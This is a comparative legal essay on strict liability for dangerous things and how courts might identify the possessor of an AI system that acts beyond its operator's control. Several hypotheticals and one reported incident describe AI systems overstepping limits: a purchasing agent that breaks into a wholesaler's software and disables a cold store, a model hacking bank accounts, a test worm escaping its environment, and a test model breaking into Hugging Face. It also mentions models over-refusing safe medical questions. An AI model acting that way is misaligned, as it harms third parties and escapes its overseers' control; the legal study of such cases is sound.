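# Who counts as the possessor of an AI system that acts beyond its operator's control

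## What is strict liability for dangerous things, and why does it need a possessor?

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm even without proof of fault. Many legal systems impose it on whoever possesses a dangerous thing, such as a car, a power line or a tiger, and they have tests for who counts as the possessor. These tests were developed for objects that one person usually holds and directs. They fit artificial intelligence (AI) systems less well, because one company may build a system, another run it on its computers and a third sell it as a service, and the system may then do something that none of them chose. If a stranger suffers harm, who has to pay can depend on who possessed the system.

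### Fault, causation and strict liability

Strict liability is part of tort law, under which people can claim compensation from others for harm they have suffered. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that the two sides need no contract or earlier dealings with each other. A loss normally stays with the person who suffers it unless there is a reason to make someone else pay. If a storm blows a healthy tree onto its owner's shed, for example, the owner pays for a new one.

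The law usually holds someone liable for harm because they were at fault, meaning that they acted intentionally or negligently. Suppose a shopkeeper mops the floor, puts out no warning sign, and a customer slips and breaks a wrist. *It's Not the Robot's Fault!* (Smith and Neznamov, 2019) sets out what an American claimant has to show in a negligence case. The shopkeeper must have owed the customer a duty and breached it by acting unreasonably, and the breach must have contributed to the injury. The injury must also be of a kind the law recognises and fall within the limits courts set on the scope of liability. If the shopkeeper did everything a careful person would have done, the claim fails and the customer bears the loss.

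A claim can fail on causation alone, meaning the link between the harm and something for which the defendant answers. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report by independent experts whom the European Commission convened as the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, gives the example of a smoke detector that stays silent during a fire. An electrician can see bad wiring, but if the fault is in the detector's software, someone has to be paid to analyse the code. Courts in most continental countries require near certainty about causation, while common law courts, such as those of England and the United States, require a probability above 50%. A claimant who falls short of the standard gets nothing, however careless the defendant was.

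Strict liability removes the need to prove fault but not the need to prove causation. If a tyre bursts on a well-maintained car in Germany and the car hits a pedestrian, the car's keeper must pay even though nobody did anything wrong. Causation is also easier to prove under statutes of this type, which require only that the car was in operation or involved in the accident. The pedestrian's own carelessness can still reduce the sum. Countries differ on which things strict liability covers. Smith and Neznamov note that the Russian civil code includes means of transport, whereas most American states leave ordinary driving to negligence law. England also leaves it to negligence law. American courts do apply strict liability to keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area.

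Strict liability and fault liability differ less sharply than their definitions suggest. Wagner (2012) points out in *Strict Liability* that courts demand more care as the danger grows, so a negligence rule for a very dangerous thing can come close to strict liability. The two rules still differ when an accident happens even though the defendant took due care. The victim bears that loss under a fault rule, while the defendant bears it under strict liability.

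Product liability is also called "strict", but it falls on the maker or seller, and the victim has to show a defect, whereas the keeper of the German car has to pay whether or not the car was defective. In the European Union, product liability covers AI products released from 9 December 2026, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign blame for AI. Wagner argued that the older European directive's defect requirement is in effect a test of negligence for faulty designs and missing warnings, because a court can find such a defect only by examining what safety measures the maker took.

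### Why somebody has to stand behind the thing

When liability depends on fault, the defendant is the person who behaved badly. But a tyre can burst without anyone being at fault, so legislators who drop the fault requirement need another way to link the harm to a person. In German law, according to Wagner, that link is the defendant's creation or control of a source of danger. The person liable under such a rule is the possessor, though each legal system has its own test for who that is and often its own word for it.

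The dangerous thing cannot itself be the liable party, because compensation comes out of somebody's assets and a thing such as a car owns nothing. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies considered what would happen if a fully autonomous car were liable. Someone would have to pay its insurance premiums or endow it with money. If the money ran short, victims would seek compensation from the person who benefited from the car, and if it only matched what existing insurance pays, making the car liable would change nothing. The group saw no need to make autonomous systems legal persons.

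That leaves a human being or a company to hold liable, and the same report gives the reasons that usually guide the choice. Under many strict liability rules, the deciding factors are benefit and control. The liable person exposed others to a risk, gained from doing so and controlled the activity. Economists put this in terms of who can avoid the harm, or insure against it, at the lowest cost. Often that is the person in control, who can repair the thing, use it less or not use it at all.

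Justice Roger Traynor of the Supreme Court of California gave a well-known statement of the insurance argument in *Escola*, a 1944 case about an exploding soda bottle. He reasoned that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public as part of doing business. An injured person can do neither after the event. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* suggests that the argument would also apply to most companies that train and deploy AI.

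The cheapest-avoidance argument for strict liability needs more explanation, because a negligence rule also gives people a reason to be careful. Wagner's answer is that negligence law affects how carefully people do something but not how much they do it. Suppose a firm earns 100 from an activity that would cause strangers 150 of harm on average. Precautions costing 10 would reduce the harm to 120, and any further precautions would cost more than they save. The firm will take the precautions under either rule, because they free it from liability under negligence and reduce what it owes by 30 under strict liability. Under negligence, the firm then keeps 90 and continues the activity, while strangers bear the remaining 120 of harm. Under strict liability, it would pay for both the precautions and that harm, lose 30 overall, and stop. Strict liability is therefore the better rule where much of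 the harm remains after everyone has been careful, while negligence is enough where care removes nearly all of it.

Firms facing such bills may abandon useful technology along with the harmful kind. The European experts acknowledged this concern but replied that unpredictable liability rules deter investment even more. They added that a statute can cap what the liable person owes, which also makes the risk easier to insure.

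For an ordinary car, all the reasons point to the owner, who benefits from the driving, decides when, where and how to use the car, takes care of maintenance and repair, and can insure it. The experts then considered an automated car. The owner still decides when to travel and enters the destination, but the producer's algorithms choose the route and speed, and the producer looks after maintenance. The experts concluded that the producer may now be a much more appropriate person to hold liable than the owner.

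The report records a long and difficult discussion of whether the producer or the owner should be liable. Most accidents in future will come from malfunctioning technology, which favours liability for the producer. But the owner still chooses when and for what purpose to use the car, and benefits from its use. The owner would probably pay either way, since a producer who had to buy the insurance would add its cost to the price of the car.

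### Control over use and control over behaviour

The word "control" has two senses in these arguments, as the reasoning behind a 1975 German draft bill shows. *Risk and Strict Liability* (Brüggemeier, 2012) quotes the drafters' reasons for strict liability. They wrote that certain indispensable activities carry risks which "cannot be completely controlled", so that people get hurt even when everyone takes the utmost care. They argued that the entrepreneur should still pay, as someone "in the position to control the risks" who can also spread the cost through insurance.

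The two statements fit together better if they concern different kinds of control, though the drafters may only have meant that control comes in degrees. Control over behaviour is the ability to determine or stop what a thing does at a given moment. Nobody has complete control of this kind over a steam engine or a dog, which is why legislators adopted strict liability. If careful people could always prevent the harm, a fault rule would protect victims well enough. Control over use is the power to decide whether, where, by whom and for what a thing is used. A railway company has that power over its trains even on the day a boiler explodes, so it makes sense for the company to pay for the harm.

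German strict liability began with Prussia's railway act of 1838, which already had this structure and was passed when Prussia had a single railway line. The act made the railway company liable for damage unless it could prove that the injured person was at fault or that an unavoidable external event was to blame. The act specified that the risky nature of railways did not count as such an event, so a company could not escape liability by arguing that trains are hard to control.

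With ordinary objects, the difference between controlling a thing's use and controlling its behaviour rarely matters, because whoever controls its use also has most of the control anyone could have over its behaviour. The person who decides where a car goes also operates the brake, and the person who takes a dog to the park holds the lead. A court can therefore look for one kind of control and expect to find the other. Automated cars weaken that connection. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies made the general point that the more autonomous a system is, the less anyone actually controls the details of its operation.

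AI systems can separate the two much further. When someone uses a chatbot to draft a contract and corrects it prompt by prompt, the two remain mostly connected. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) predicts that courts would probably hold the user liable for errors in such a contract, because the user had substantial control over the text. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a user tells a powerful model to make money, and the model does so by hacking into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. The user decided to put the model to work and for what purpose, but had almost no control over the hacking.

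Even when an operator has lost control of an AI system, the developer does not necessarily have it. In machine learning, engineers fit a mathematical model to large amounts of data instead of writing out the instructions a system will follow. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) explains that the resulting system often performs poorly when real conditions differ even slightly from those in the data. The developer shapes the system's tendencies in advance but does not determine what it will do on a particular occasion.

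If a court defines the possessor as whoever controls how an AI system is used, it will choose someone who may have been unable to prevent the harm. If the test is control over the system's behaviour, the possessor may be the developer, or there may be no possessor at all. American law leans towards the holder of the thing. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that American courts typically refuse to impose strict liability on the manufacturer of a dangerous object once it has left the manufacturer's possession.

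### The parties behind an AI system

Several parties usually stand between an AI model and the people it affects. The developer trains the model. Training produces the model weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. The host runs the computers that the model operates on, the deployer uses the model in a service, and the user gives it tasks. Increasingly, the service is an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. One company can fill several of these roles. Real supply chains are longer, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues also count the people who collect and label the training data and the manufacturers who build AI into other products.

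In a hypothetical case, the roles fall to different parties. A developer trains a model and a host runs it. A deployer uses the model to build a purchasing agent, which it sells to restaurants. A restaurant owner, the user, tells the agent to find the cheapest fish in the region by Friday. A wholesaler that has never dealt with any of them keeps its prices behind a login. Although nobody told it to break in, the agent exploits a flaw in the wholesaler's software to get the prices. In doing so, it overwrites the order records and shuts off the controls of a cold store, and by morning the stock has spoiled.

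Strict liability typically covers physical harm to people and property but not purely financial loss, and European legal systems disagree on whether destroyed data counts as lost property. The wholesaler's ruined fish is physical property, so that dispute doesn't arise.

To win on fault, the wholesaler must show that one of the four failed to take reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a developer that neglected sensible precautions could plausibly be liable in such a case, but they warn that courts might call the injury unforeseeable, which usually defeats the claim. The wholesaler also does not hold the logs that contain the evidence. *Acting with AI* (2026) defends a version of fault liability for AI agents but concedes that strict liability compensates victims better where such evidence is truly unavailable. It adds that missing logs are not a neutral fact when the developer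 or deployer controlled the logging. If all four took reasonable care, the wholesaler has no fault claim against any of them.

Strict liability would spare the wholesaler that inquiry, provided the law treated the agent as a dangerous thing. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator held responsible. The wholesaler would then need to know whom to sue. The restaurant owner set the task and wanted the cheap fish. The deployer chose the model, gave the agent its tools and collects a fee. The host has the machines and can switch them off, and the developer trained the model and can retrain it. With an ordinary car, the owner had the equivalent of nearly all these powers.

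## Does an AI system count as a dangerous source?

The wholesaler with the spoiled fish needs to find a possessor only if a strict-liability rule covers the purchasing agent. Otherwise it has to prove that someone was careless. Countries differ on which things strict liability covers. German legislators list dangerous things individually, including cars and railways. The Russian civil code has a list that judges can extend, while English and American judges apply general tests of dangerousness that courts developed.

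### Russia: an object or an activity?

Article 1079 of the Russian civil code imposes strict liability for activities that increase the danger to other people. Its examples include construction work and the use of vehicles, machinery, high-voltage electricity, explosives and strong poisons. The possessor escapes liability by proving that an irresistible outside force caused the harm or that the victim intended it.

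The code does not define a "source of increased danger". Nguyen (2023) compares Vietnamese and Russian scholarship on the term in *The Concept of a Source of Increased Danger* and sets out the theories Russian scholars have offered. Krasavchikov held that the source is a material object whose special properties make it dangerous to use, hold or store. Antimonov thought it was an action or a system of actions, never a thing. Fleishits located the danger in the properties of things or in forces of nature. Krasavchikov objected that, on this view, nobody could say who should pay for earthquake damage.

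The choice of theory makes little difference for a car, but it matters for AI. A driverless truck is a material object, while the purchasing agent is software on rented computers, and the computers are not what makes it dangerous. Antimonov's theory fits the agent more easily, because running it is an activity. A court would still have to decide whether the activity belongs to the restaurant owner, the deployer or the host.

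Being immaterial does not by itself rule software out as a dangerous source. Vargas Tinoco (2025), in *Inteligencia artificial, ¿una "cosa peligrosa"?*, points out that Colombian law recognises incorporeal things, so AI can legally be a "thing" there. He finds the label "thing" too crude for something that learns and draws its own inferences, and thinks the traditional idea of dangerousness also needs revision.

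Russia's Supreme Court leaned towards the activity theory in a 2010 ruling. In Nguyen's paraphrase, the ruling defines a source of increased danger as any activity that is highly likely to harm others because people cannot fully control it. The definition also covers the use, transport and storage of dangerous objects. Russian judges may add activities that the code does not list, whereas Vietnamese courts, according to Nguyen, cannot extend the list in their code.

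AI systems easily meet the control criterion. Even a spam filter does, since nobody fully controls its output, so the likely severity of the harm has to separate dangerous systems from harmless ones. Ivanova (2026), in *Determining the Range of Persons Liable for Harm Caused by a Highly Automated Vehicle*, reports that Russian scholars agree that driverless vehicles qualify. Izhaev and Kuteynikov (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems and Non-Contractual Civil Liability*, add drones and surgical robots. These machines can all hit or cut someone, so they are little help in deciding whether an agent that acts only through other people's computers qualifies.

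Judges have wide discretion in deciding what counts as a source of increased danger. Algazin and Koryuchina (2023), in *The Legal Concept of "Source of Increased Danger"*, complain that judges follow their inner conviction without clear limits, and note that courts already include electric scooters. They want a statutory definition, but their own is broader still, because it treats the source as a situation that includes the weather, the street lighting and the behaviour of everyone involved. It would be hard to name the possessor of such a source, since parts of it, such as the weather, have no possessor.

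*On the Concept and Attributes of a Source of Increased Danger* (2026) argues that the definition should not refer to a lack of human control. It accepts both dangerous objects and dangerous activities as sources. Its general criteria are an increased potential for harm and an outcome that people cannot predict well enough. For Article 1079, the activity must also be lawful. For objects, it adds hazardous properties, involvement in human activity, and a person's ability or inability to ensure safe use.

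Most AI agents that could do serious damage would probably qualify under either definition, because their behaviour is hard to predict as well as control. Dropping the control criterion would matter more in borderline cases. Under the 2010 wording, a company with constant monitoring and a reliable off switch could argue that its system is not a dangerous source because the company has full control over it. Without the control criterion, that argument would be much weaker, although the company could still use some of it on the question of safe use.

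The other conditions could narrow the rule. A criminal who runs a stolen model to commit fraud is not engaged in a lawful activity, so the victim might have to rely on ordinary fault liability, though fault should be easy to prove against a fraudster. Article 1079 also requires proof that the source belongs to someone, so a model copy that belonged to nobody might fall outside the article, however dangerous it was.

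### The common-law tests

The English rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher*. In the 1860s John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They failed to seal some old shafts beneath it, and the water burst through into Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. The courts held Rylands liable even though he had not been careless himself, because anyone who brings onto their land something likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage if it does. The House of Lords confirmed the decision in 1868 and limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, which English judges now take to mean extraordinary and unusual ones.

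The rule in Rylands v Fletcher protects interests in land, and English courts do not allow claims for personal injury under it. A model that copies itself out of a company's data centre resembles the flood in that case, at least metaphorically. But the purchasing agent sent only commands over the internet to the wholesaler's premises, and an English court would have to greatly broaden the idea of an escape to cover that.

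American courts developed a broader rule about "abnormally dangerous" activities. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Common usage was only one of six factors that courts weighed under the older Second Restatement, but Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, emphasises that under the Third it rules out strict liability altogether.

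### Training, releasing or running a model

For AI, the result depends largely on which activity the court examines. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil focuses on developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and compares it with blasting and keeping a pet tiger. Weil has acknowledged that this would significantly extend existing law. Only a few companies train such models, so the activity is uncommon. Training by itself harms no outsider, but testing can. In a hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The developer still possesses the model at that point, just as the tiger's owner possesses the tiger.

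Releasing a model is also uncommon, and van der Merwe and colleagues think that developing and releasing frontier systems "could conceivably" qualify. But American courts are reluctant to hold makers and sellers strictly liable for dangerous things they have parted with. The Third Restatement explains that the danger of guns lies in their improper use, not their sale. A developer that hands over a copy of its model weights could make the same argument. The argument is weaker for a developer that keeps the model on its own computers and sells access, because it never parts with the model.

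Running a model is the closest match to blasting, since the person doing it sets the dangerous thing in motion. Common usage is an obstacle, however, because offices and households run AI models every day. A court could define the activity more narrowly, such as running an agent that can break into computer systems, but even that may not stay uncommon for long. Ramakrishnan cites an April 2026 prediction by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that open-source Chinese models would match his company's new hacking capabilities within a year and a half.

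Under the Third Restatement's common-usage condition, the case for strict liability therefore gets weaker as more people run dangerous AI models, even though the total risk grows. Driving is already so common that most American states don't impose strict liability for it.

### The case for strict liability

Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that no precaution fully removes, because safeguards on such complex systems will always be imperfect. "Ultrahazardous" is an older term for "abnormally dangerous." Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from working out, from current research, what reasonable care requires. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, adds that the makers of AI admit they do not know what their technology can do.

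Porcaro's main example is an incident from July 2026. A model that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and several other services, and OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. The reported data loss was fairly harmless, consisting of answers to a test of hacking ability. The incident gives less support for strict liability than it appears to because, by Porcaro's account, OpenAI ran the test with few safeguards, which a court could call negligence. A break-in that happened despite every reasonable precaution would be a better example.

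Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for risks of physical harm, which leaves out stolen data and financial loss. He suggests that a court or state legislature might extend it to cover them. Under his proposal, the hosting provider and the user might be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could claim the whole sum from either. Weil would hold the developer liable. Supporters of strict liability agree that AI is dangerous enough to justify it, but they disagree about who possesses the system.

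### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan mainly objects that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models cause, while much of the benefit goes to other people. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet. He thinks no court would, or should, make the developer pay just for releasing a model that teaches well. Such liability would give the developer a reason to make its models less useful. A model might refuse to explain safe doses of a common medicine, for example, because some users could misuse the answer.

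Weil and the economist Steven Shavell reply that governments should reward such benefits with subsidies and keep liability strict. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about any particular answer. The developer would still save money by refusing to answer the question about doses, however much public money it received. Only a subsidy for each useful capability in each setting would solve the problem, and he doubts that any legislature could design one.

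Supporters of strict liability can fall back on a narrower rule that covers only abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. This addresses the example of the programming teacher. Ramakrishnan responds that the boundary is hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid on its own looks abnormally dangerous, but he asks how a court should classify one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code. People who protect computer systems need those abilities too. Drawing the boundary is hard, but the law already draws similar ones for explosives and animals, and a statute could list the capabilities it covers.

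Weil's strongest argument concerns harm that no known precaution would have prevented. A negligence claim depends on what the defendant should have done differently, and Weil argues that a court cannot identify this when a model develops dangerous behaviour that current science cannot predict. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania decision under which a drug company breaches its duty of care by marketing a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

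That reply works well for a model that no sensible company would have released, but less well for one whose release was reasonable because its benefits outweighed a small remaining risk. If that risk causes harm, the developer has done nothing wrong, so the victim bears the loss. Ramakrishnan accepts this result to keep useful models available, while Weil does not.

They also disagree about proof. Weil points out that a victim must show both that the developer did too little testing and that more testing would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax such requirements when enforcing them would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. He would also let a jury infer negligence from a clear malfunction, including behaviour that closely resembles a crime. Under that rule, the wholesaler could get its case to a jury by showing that the agent broke into its system,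 though the developer could still win by convincing the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

A separate argument for negligence concerns disasters too large for the developer to pay for. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three safety programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to others | Company's expected loss if liable |
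|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The company's own loss is small because it can lose no more than its $5 billion. Under strict liability, moving from the basic to the advanced programme costs $40 million more and saves the company only $25 million, so it stays with the basic one. Under a negligence rule, if courts regard the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company pays $50 million for that programme and owes no damages. The basic programme has an expected cost of $60 million, so the company chooses the advanced one.

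Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but with these figures the incentive is too small. If courts required that programme, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, and it would do better to keep the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. Negligence improves on strict liability here only if reasonable care is fairly cheap. Neither rule leads the company to choose the programme that is best for everyone, which is one reason Ramakrishnan also wants regulation before harm occurs.

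If negligence remains the main rule, it matters much less who possesses an AI system. A developer can be careless in guarding its model weights, and a user in what it asks an agent to do, whether or not either counts as the possessor. But victims who cannot trace their loss to anyone's carelessness bear it themselves.

### Covering only some systems

A working group of the German states saw no need for a new general strict liability for the makers and operators of all autonomous systems. The keeper of a driverless car is already strictly liable and must carry insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. The group's conclusions appear in *KI-Haftung im Straßenverkehr/Haftung beim autonomen Fahren* (2023), a set of papers from the Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag, an annual conference on traffic law.

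This is convincing for cars, but it does not help the wholesaler, because German strict liability depends on specific statutes and the one for vehicles does not cover a purchasing agent. At the same conference, Martin Stadler, an insurance lawyer at Allianz, explained that one rule for all AI would be a poor fit because an AI system that rejects a job applicant does a very different kind of harm from a driverless car that badly injures a child.

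Legislators could instead apply strict liability only to high-risk systems. Izhaev and Kuteynikov propose this for Russia. They would hold the developer liable instead of the possessor, since developers have more influence over safety. Low-risk systems would stay under fault liability. Foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products, would also stay under fault liability unless someone uses them to build a high-risk product.

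The main difficulty is deciding what "high-risk" means. Vargas Tinoco shows that the European Union's AI regulation uses different criteria from those traditional in liability law. The regulation classifies many systems by their purpose and also covers risks to fundamental rights, so software that screens job applicants can be high-risk even though it poses no physical danger. A tool that buys fish for restaurants would probably count as low-risk, yet one destroyed a cold store full of stock. Classifying systems by their intended purpose works badly for agents that can do many things outside it. A test based on a system's capabilities would catch more of these cases, but it would again require drawing lines between them.

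### Where AI counts as a dangerous source today

Existing statutes mostly cover AI as part of the machine that contains it. German keeper liability covers driverless cars, and a 2021 act on autonomous driving left it in place. Vietnam's AI law goes further and makes deployers of high-risk systems pay for harm even when they have followed the rules.

Elsewhere, most measures are only proposals. A Russian draft law on automated vehicles would keep these vehicles under Article 1079, but Ivanova reports that its drafters had not submitted it to parliament. The model AI law of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, is only a template for national legislation. In 2020 the European Parliament recommended strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. The European Commission instead proposed a fault-based directive, which it later withdrew.

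In the United States, Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. California has passed a law that stops defendants from arguing that they are not liable because an AI system acted autonomously, but the victim still needs a separate ground for holding the defendant liable.

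## How does the law decide who possesses a dangerous thing?

Once a strict-liability rule covers a thing, courts have to decide who possesses it. Russian, French, German and English law combine four elements in different ways: legal title, physical holding, benefit, and the power to decide how the thing is used. Someone who drives their own car has all four, so the tests usually give the same answer. They can give different answers when one person owns a thing and another uses it, as often happens with ladders, horses and leased lorries.

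### Russia: a lawful ground for possession

Article 1079(1) of the Russian civil code makes the person or company that lawfully possesses a source of danger liable for the harm it causes. Ownership is the most obvious lawful ground for possession. The article also lists leases, powers of attorney to drive a vehicle and official orders transferring the source, and it allows other grounds.

Russia's Supreme Court applied the article to a family car in *Case No. 81-KG24-5-K8* (2024). A father had given his son a one-year power of attorney to drive his car. The son, who had no liability insurance, caused a collision that damaged another car. The district court ordered the father to pay because it thought a power of attorney without insurance did not properly transfer possession. Two higher courts agreed. The Supreme Court overturned the appeal rulings and ordered a new appeal hearing. It said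 the article lists a power of attorney as a lawful ground for possession, and that insurance is at most one piece of evidence when the parties dispute a transfer.

The ruling describes the possessor as the person who had legal authority to use the source, actually held it and was using it when the harm occurred. "Lawful" refers only to that authority, so a driver who breaks the traffic rules can still be the lawful possessor. Ability to pay is not part of the test, so the owner of the damaged car could have a claim against an uninsured driver and none against the Mazda's owner.

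An employee driving a vehicle holds and uses it just as the son did, but is not its possessor. The Supreme Court quoted Russia's compulsory motor insurance law, which excludes from its definition of possessor anyone who drives as part of their work duties, including under a contract for services. The son had received his own right to use the car, whereas an employee gets the keys to do the employer's business, and the employer can redirect the lorry or give it to another driver. The employer is therefore still using the lorry, through the employee. After paying the victim, the employer can recover the money from the employee under Article 1081 of *The Civil Code of the Russian Federation* (1994), unless another law sets a different amount.

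Under the code's rules on vehicle leases, liability also depends on who supplies the driver. If a company leases a lorry without a driver, Article 648 makes the lessee liable for harm to outsiders. If the lorry comes with a crew, Article 640 makes the lessor liable, even though the lessee chooses the cargo and the destination.

### France: use, direction and control

French courts ask who had custody (*garde*) of the thing. The civil code makes people liable for harm done by things in their custody but does not define the word. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, defined it in 1941 in *Franck*, a case about a stolen car. *La responsabilité civile*, a set of teaching notes by Delebecque, summarizes custody as independent mastery of the thing, meaning its use, direction and control. The rule covers almost every kind of thing. Some scholars wanted to limit it to dangerous things,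 but the courts found that unworkable, so a person hurt by a falling ladder does not have to prove that ladders are dangerous.

*La responsabilité du fait des choses*, a French university course text, explains custody as a compromise between ownership and use. The owner of a rented machine may have no real power over it, but the person using it is often the victim. The modern rule grew out of an 1896 case about an industrial accident, and workers would have no one to sue if they had custody of the machines that injured them.

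The course text defines direction as the power to decide what a thing is used for, such as picking fruit with a ladder. It defines control as the power to give instructions about how to use the thing. Both are powers over the thing's use, not its behaviour.

Courts presume that the owner has custody, but the owner can prove that it passed to someone else. A shopper who borrows a supermarket trolley acquires custody of it. In 2009, a court held that a customer who hired a quad bike for a guided excursion had also acquired custody, even though the hire company's guide chose the route. An employer, however, keeps custody of the things employees use in their work.

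These results are hard to explain by how much freedom the user had. The course text compares a worker who picks fruit from an employer's ladder with a neighbour who borrows a ladder to mend a roof. Both have about the same freedom, yet only the neighbour acquires custody. The text concludes that judges really look for the person who profits from the activity. This explains the two ladder examples well, but the quad bike less well, because the hire company also made money from the ride.

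Belgian courts developed a similar test, under which a person has custody of a thing if they use it on their own account, or enjoy or keep it, with the power to supervise, direct and control it. They also found the test hard to apply to ladders. In *Cour de cassation, 1re chambre, 20 mars 2003* (2006), a man was picking plums with his neighbour's ladder, as he had done for ten years, while the neighbour was on holiday. The rotten ladder gave way and he broke his leg. An appeal court held that the owner still had custody. Belgium's highest court overturned that decision because neither the long habit nor the man's limited use of the ladder justified the conclusion. Yet in 1979 it had let a similar finding stand against the owner of a ladder whose neighbour was picking pears with permission.

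A commentary published with the plum decision criticizes such outcomes as hard to predict and suggests that judges tend to choose the person who could, at least in theory, have prevented the harm. If so, the idea of fault still influences who pays, even though the rule does not require proof of fault.

### Germany: use on one's own account

The German statute that makes a vehicle's keeper strictly liable does not define "keeper", so the Federal Court of Justice has supplied a definition. The keeper is the person who uses the vehicle on their own account and has the power over it that such use requires. In practice, this person benefits from the vehicle, pays for things like fuel, insurance and repairs, and decides when it travels and who drives it.

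The keeper does not have to own the vehicle. In 1983 the court held that the lessee under an ordinary long-term lease was the keeper, not the leasing company. The lessee paid the running costs and decided on the journeys. In a short rental, such as a weekend car hire, the rental company normally remains the keeper. The customer decides where the car goes, but the company continues to maintain and insure it.

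An employee driver is not the keeper, because the employer pays for the vehicle and decides on its use. The driver may still be liable under a separate rule. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the research services of the German Bundestag, explains that the law presumes the driver was at fault, but a driver who proves due care is not liable. The keeper is liable even after taking due care, except in cases of force majeure, meaning an extraordinary external event.

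### England: owning or holding an animal

England has an equivalent rule for animals, though not for vehicles. The Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species, such as a tiger, strictly liable for the damage it does. The keeper of any other animal is strictly liable only under narrower conditions.

Section 6 of the Act defines a keeper as a person who owns or possesses the animal. If a child under sixteen owns or possesses it, the head of the child's household is also a keeper. The definition does not require a keeper to benefit from the animal or have the power to decide how it is used. An owner who lends a horse to a friend for the summer is still a keeper, even if the friend makes every decision about it.

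An animal can have several keepers, because either owning or possessing it is enough to make someone a keeper. In *Flack v Hudson* (2000), a woman died after the horse she was riding took fright at farm machinery and threw her. She and the horse's owner were both its keepers, and the Court of Appeal held that one keeper could be liable to another.

Physically holding an animal does not always make someone its keeper, however. The Act exempts a person who takes in an animal only to stop it causing damage or to return it to its owner. Employees are probably not keepers either. When a keeper's servant is in charge of an animal, the Act treats the servant's knowledge of the animal as the keeper's. That wording would make little sense if a groom became a keeper by leading a horse.

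### One lorry under four tests

Suppose a haulage firm leases a lorry for three years, pays its running costs and has an employee drive it. A tyre bursts during a delivery, and the lorry hits a parked car. The table shows who would be the possessor under each test.

| Test | Leasing company | Haulage firm | Employee driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: possession on a lawful ground | No, if it proves the lease | Yes | No |
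| France: use, direction and control | No, if it proves that custody passed to the firm | Yes | No |
| Germany: use on one's own account, with power over use | No | Yes | No, but presumed at fault as driver |
| England: ownership or possession | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The English row treats the lorry as if it were an animal. In a real English case, the owner of the parked car would have to prove negligence. France has had a separate statute for road accidents since 1985, but its courts also use the idea of custody when applying that statute, as they did with the quad bike.

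The haulage firm is a possessor under all four tests, though for different reasons. In Russia the firm needs the lease as its legal ground for possession, so the leasing company might be liable if the lease is void. German courts look at who actually pays for the lorry and decides on its journeys, and give less weight to whether the contract is valid.

The tests' results differ more for a weekend rental. The customer would be the possessor in Russia and probably in France, while the rental company would normally remain the keeper in Germany. Both would be keepers under the English definition. German law gives more weight to who benefits from the thing and pays for it over the long term, while Russian and French law give more weight to who was entitled to use it, or directed its use, at the time.

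### How much control over behaviour the tests require

None of the four tests requires the possessor to control what the thing does at the moment of the accident. In Russia, the lack of such control is part of the reason for liability. Deryugina (2020) argues in *Legal Features of the Tort Obligations* that the possessor bears the risk of losing proper control over the source of danger, however that happens. A company whose lorry's brakes fail without warning therefore can't escape liability by proving that nobody could have stopped the lorry.

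Under the French formula, a person can have "control" of a car even when he is unable to steer or brake. In *Trichard*, decided in December 1964, the driver had an epileptic seizure, lost consciousness and caused an accident. The Cour de cassation held him liable because a temporary loss of consciousness caused by a physical disorder was not the kind of event that could release him from liability.

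The decision is easier to understand if custody means control over use. Trichard had decided to drive that car on that road, and nobody else took charge of it when he lost consciousness. French law excuses a person with custody when an outside event made the harm unavoidable, but a seizure is not an outside event.

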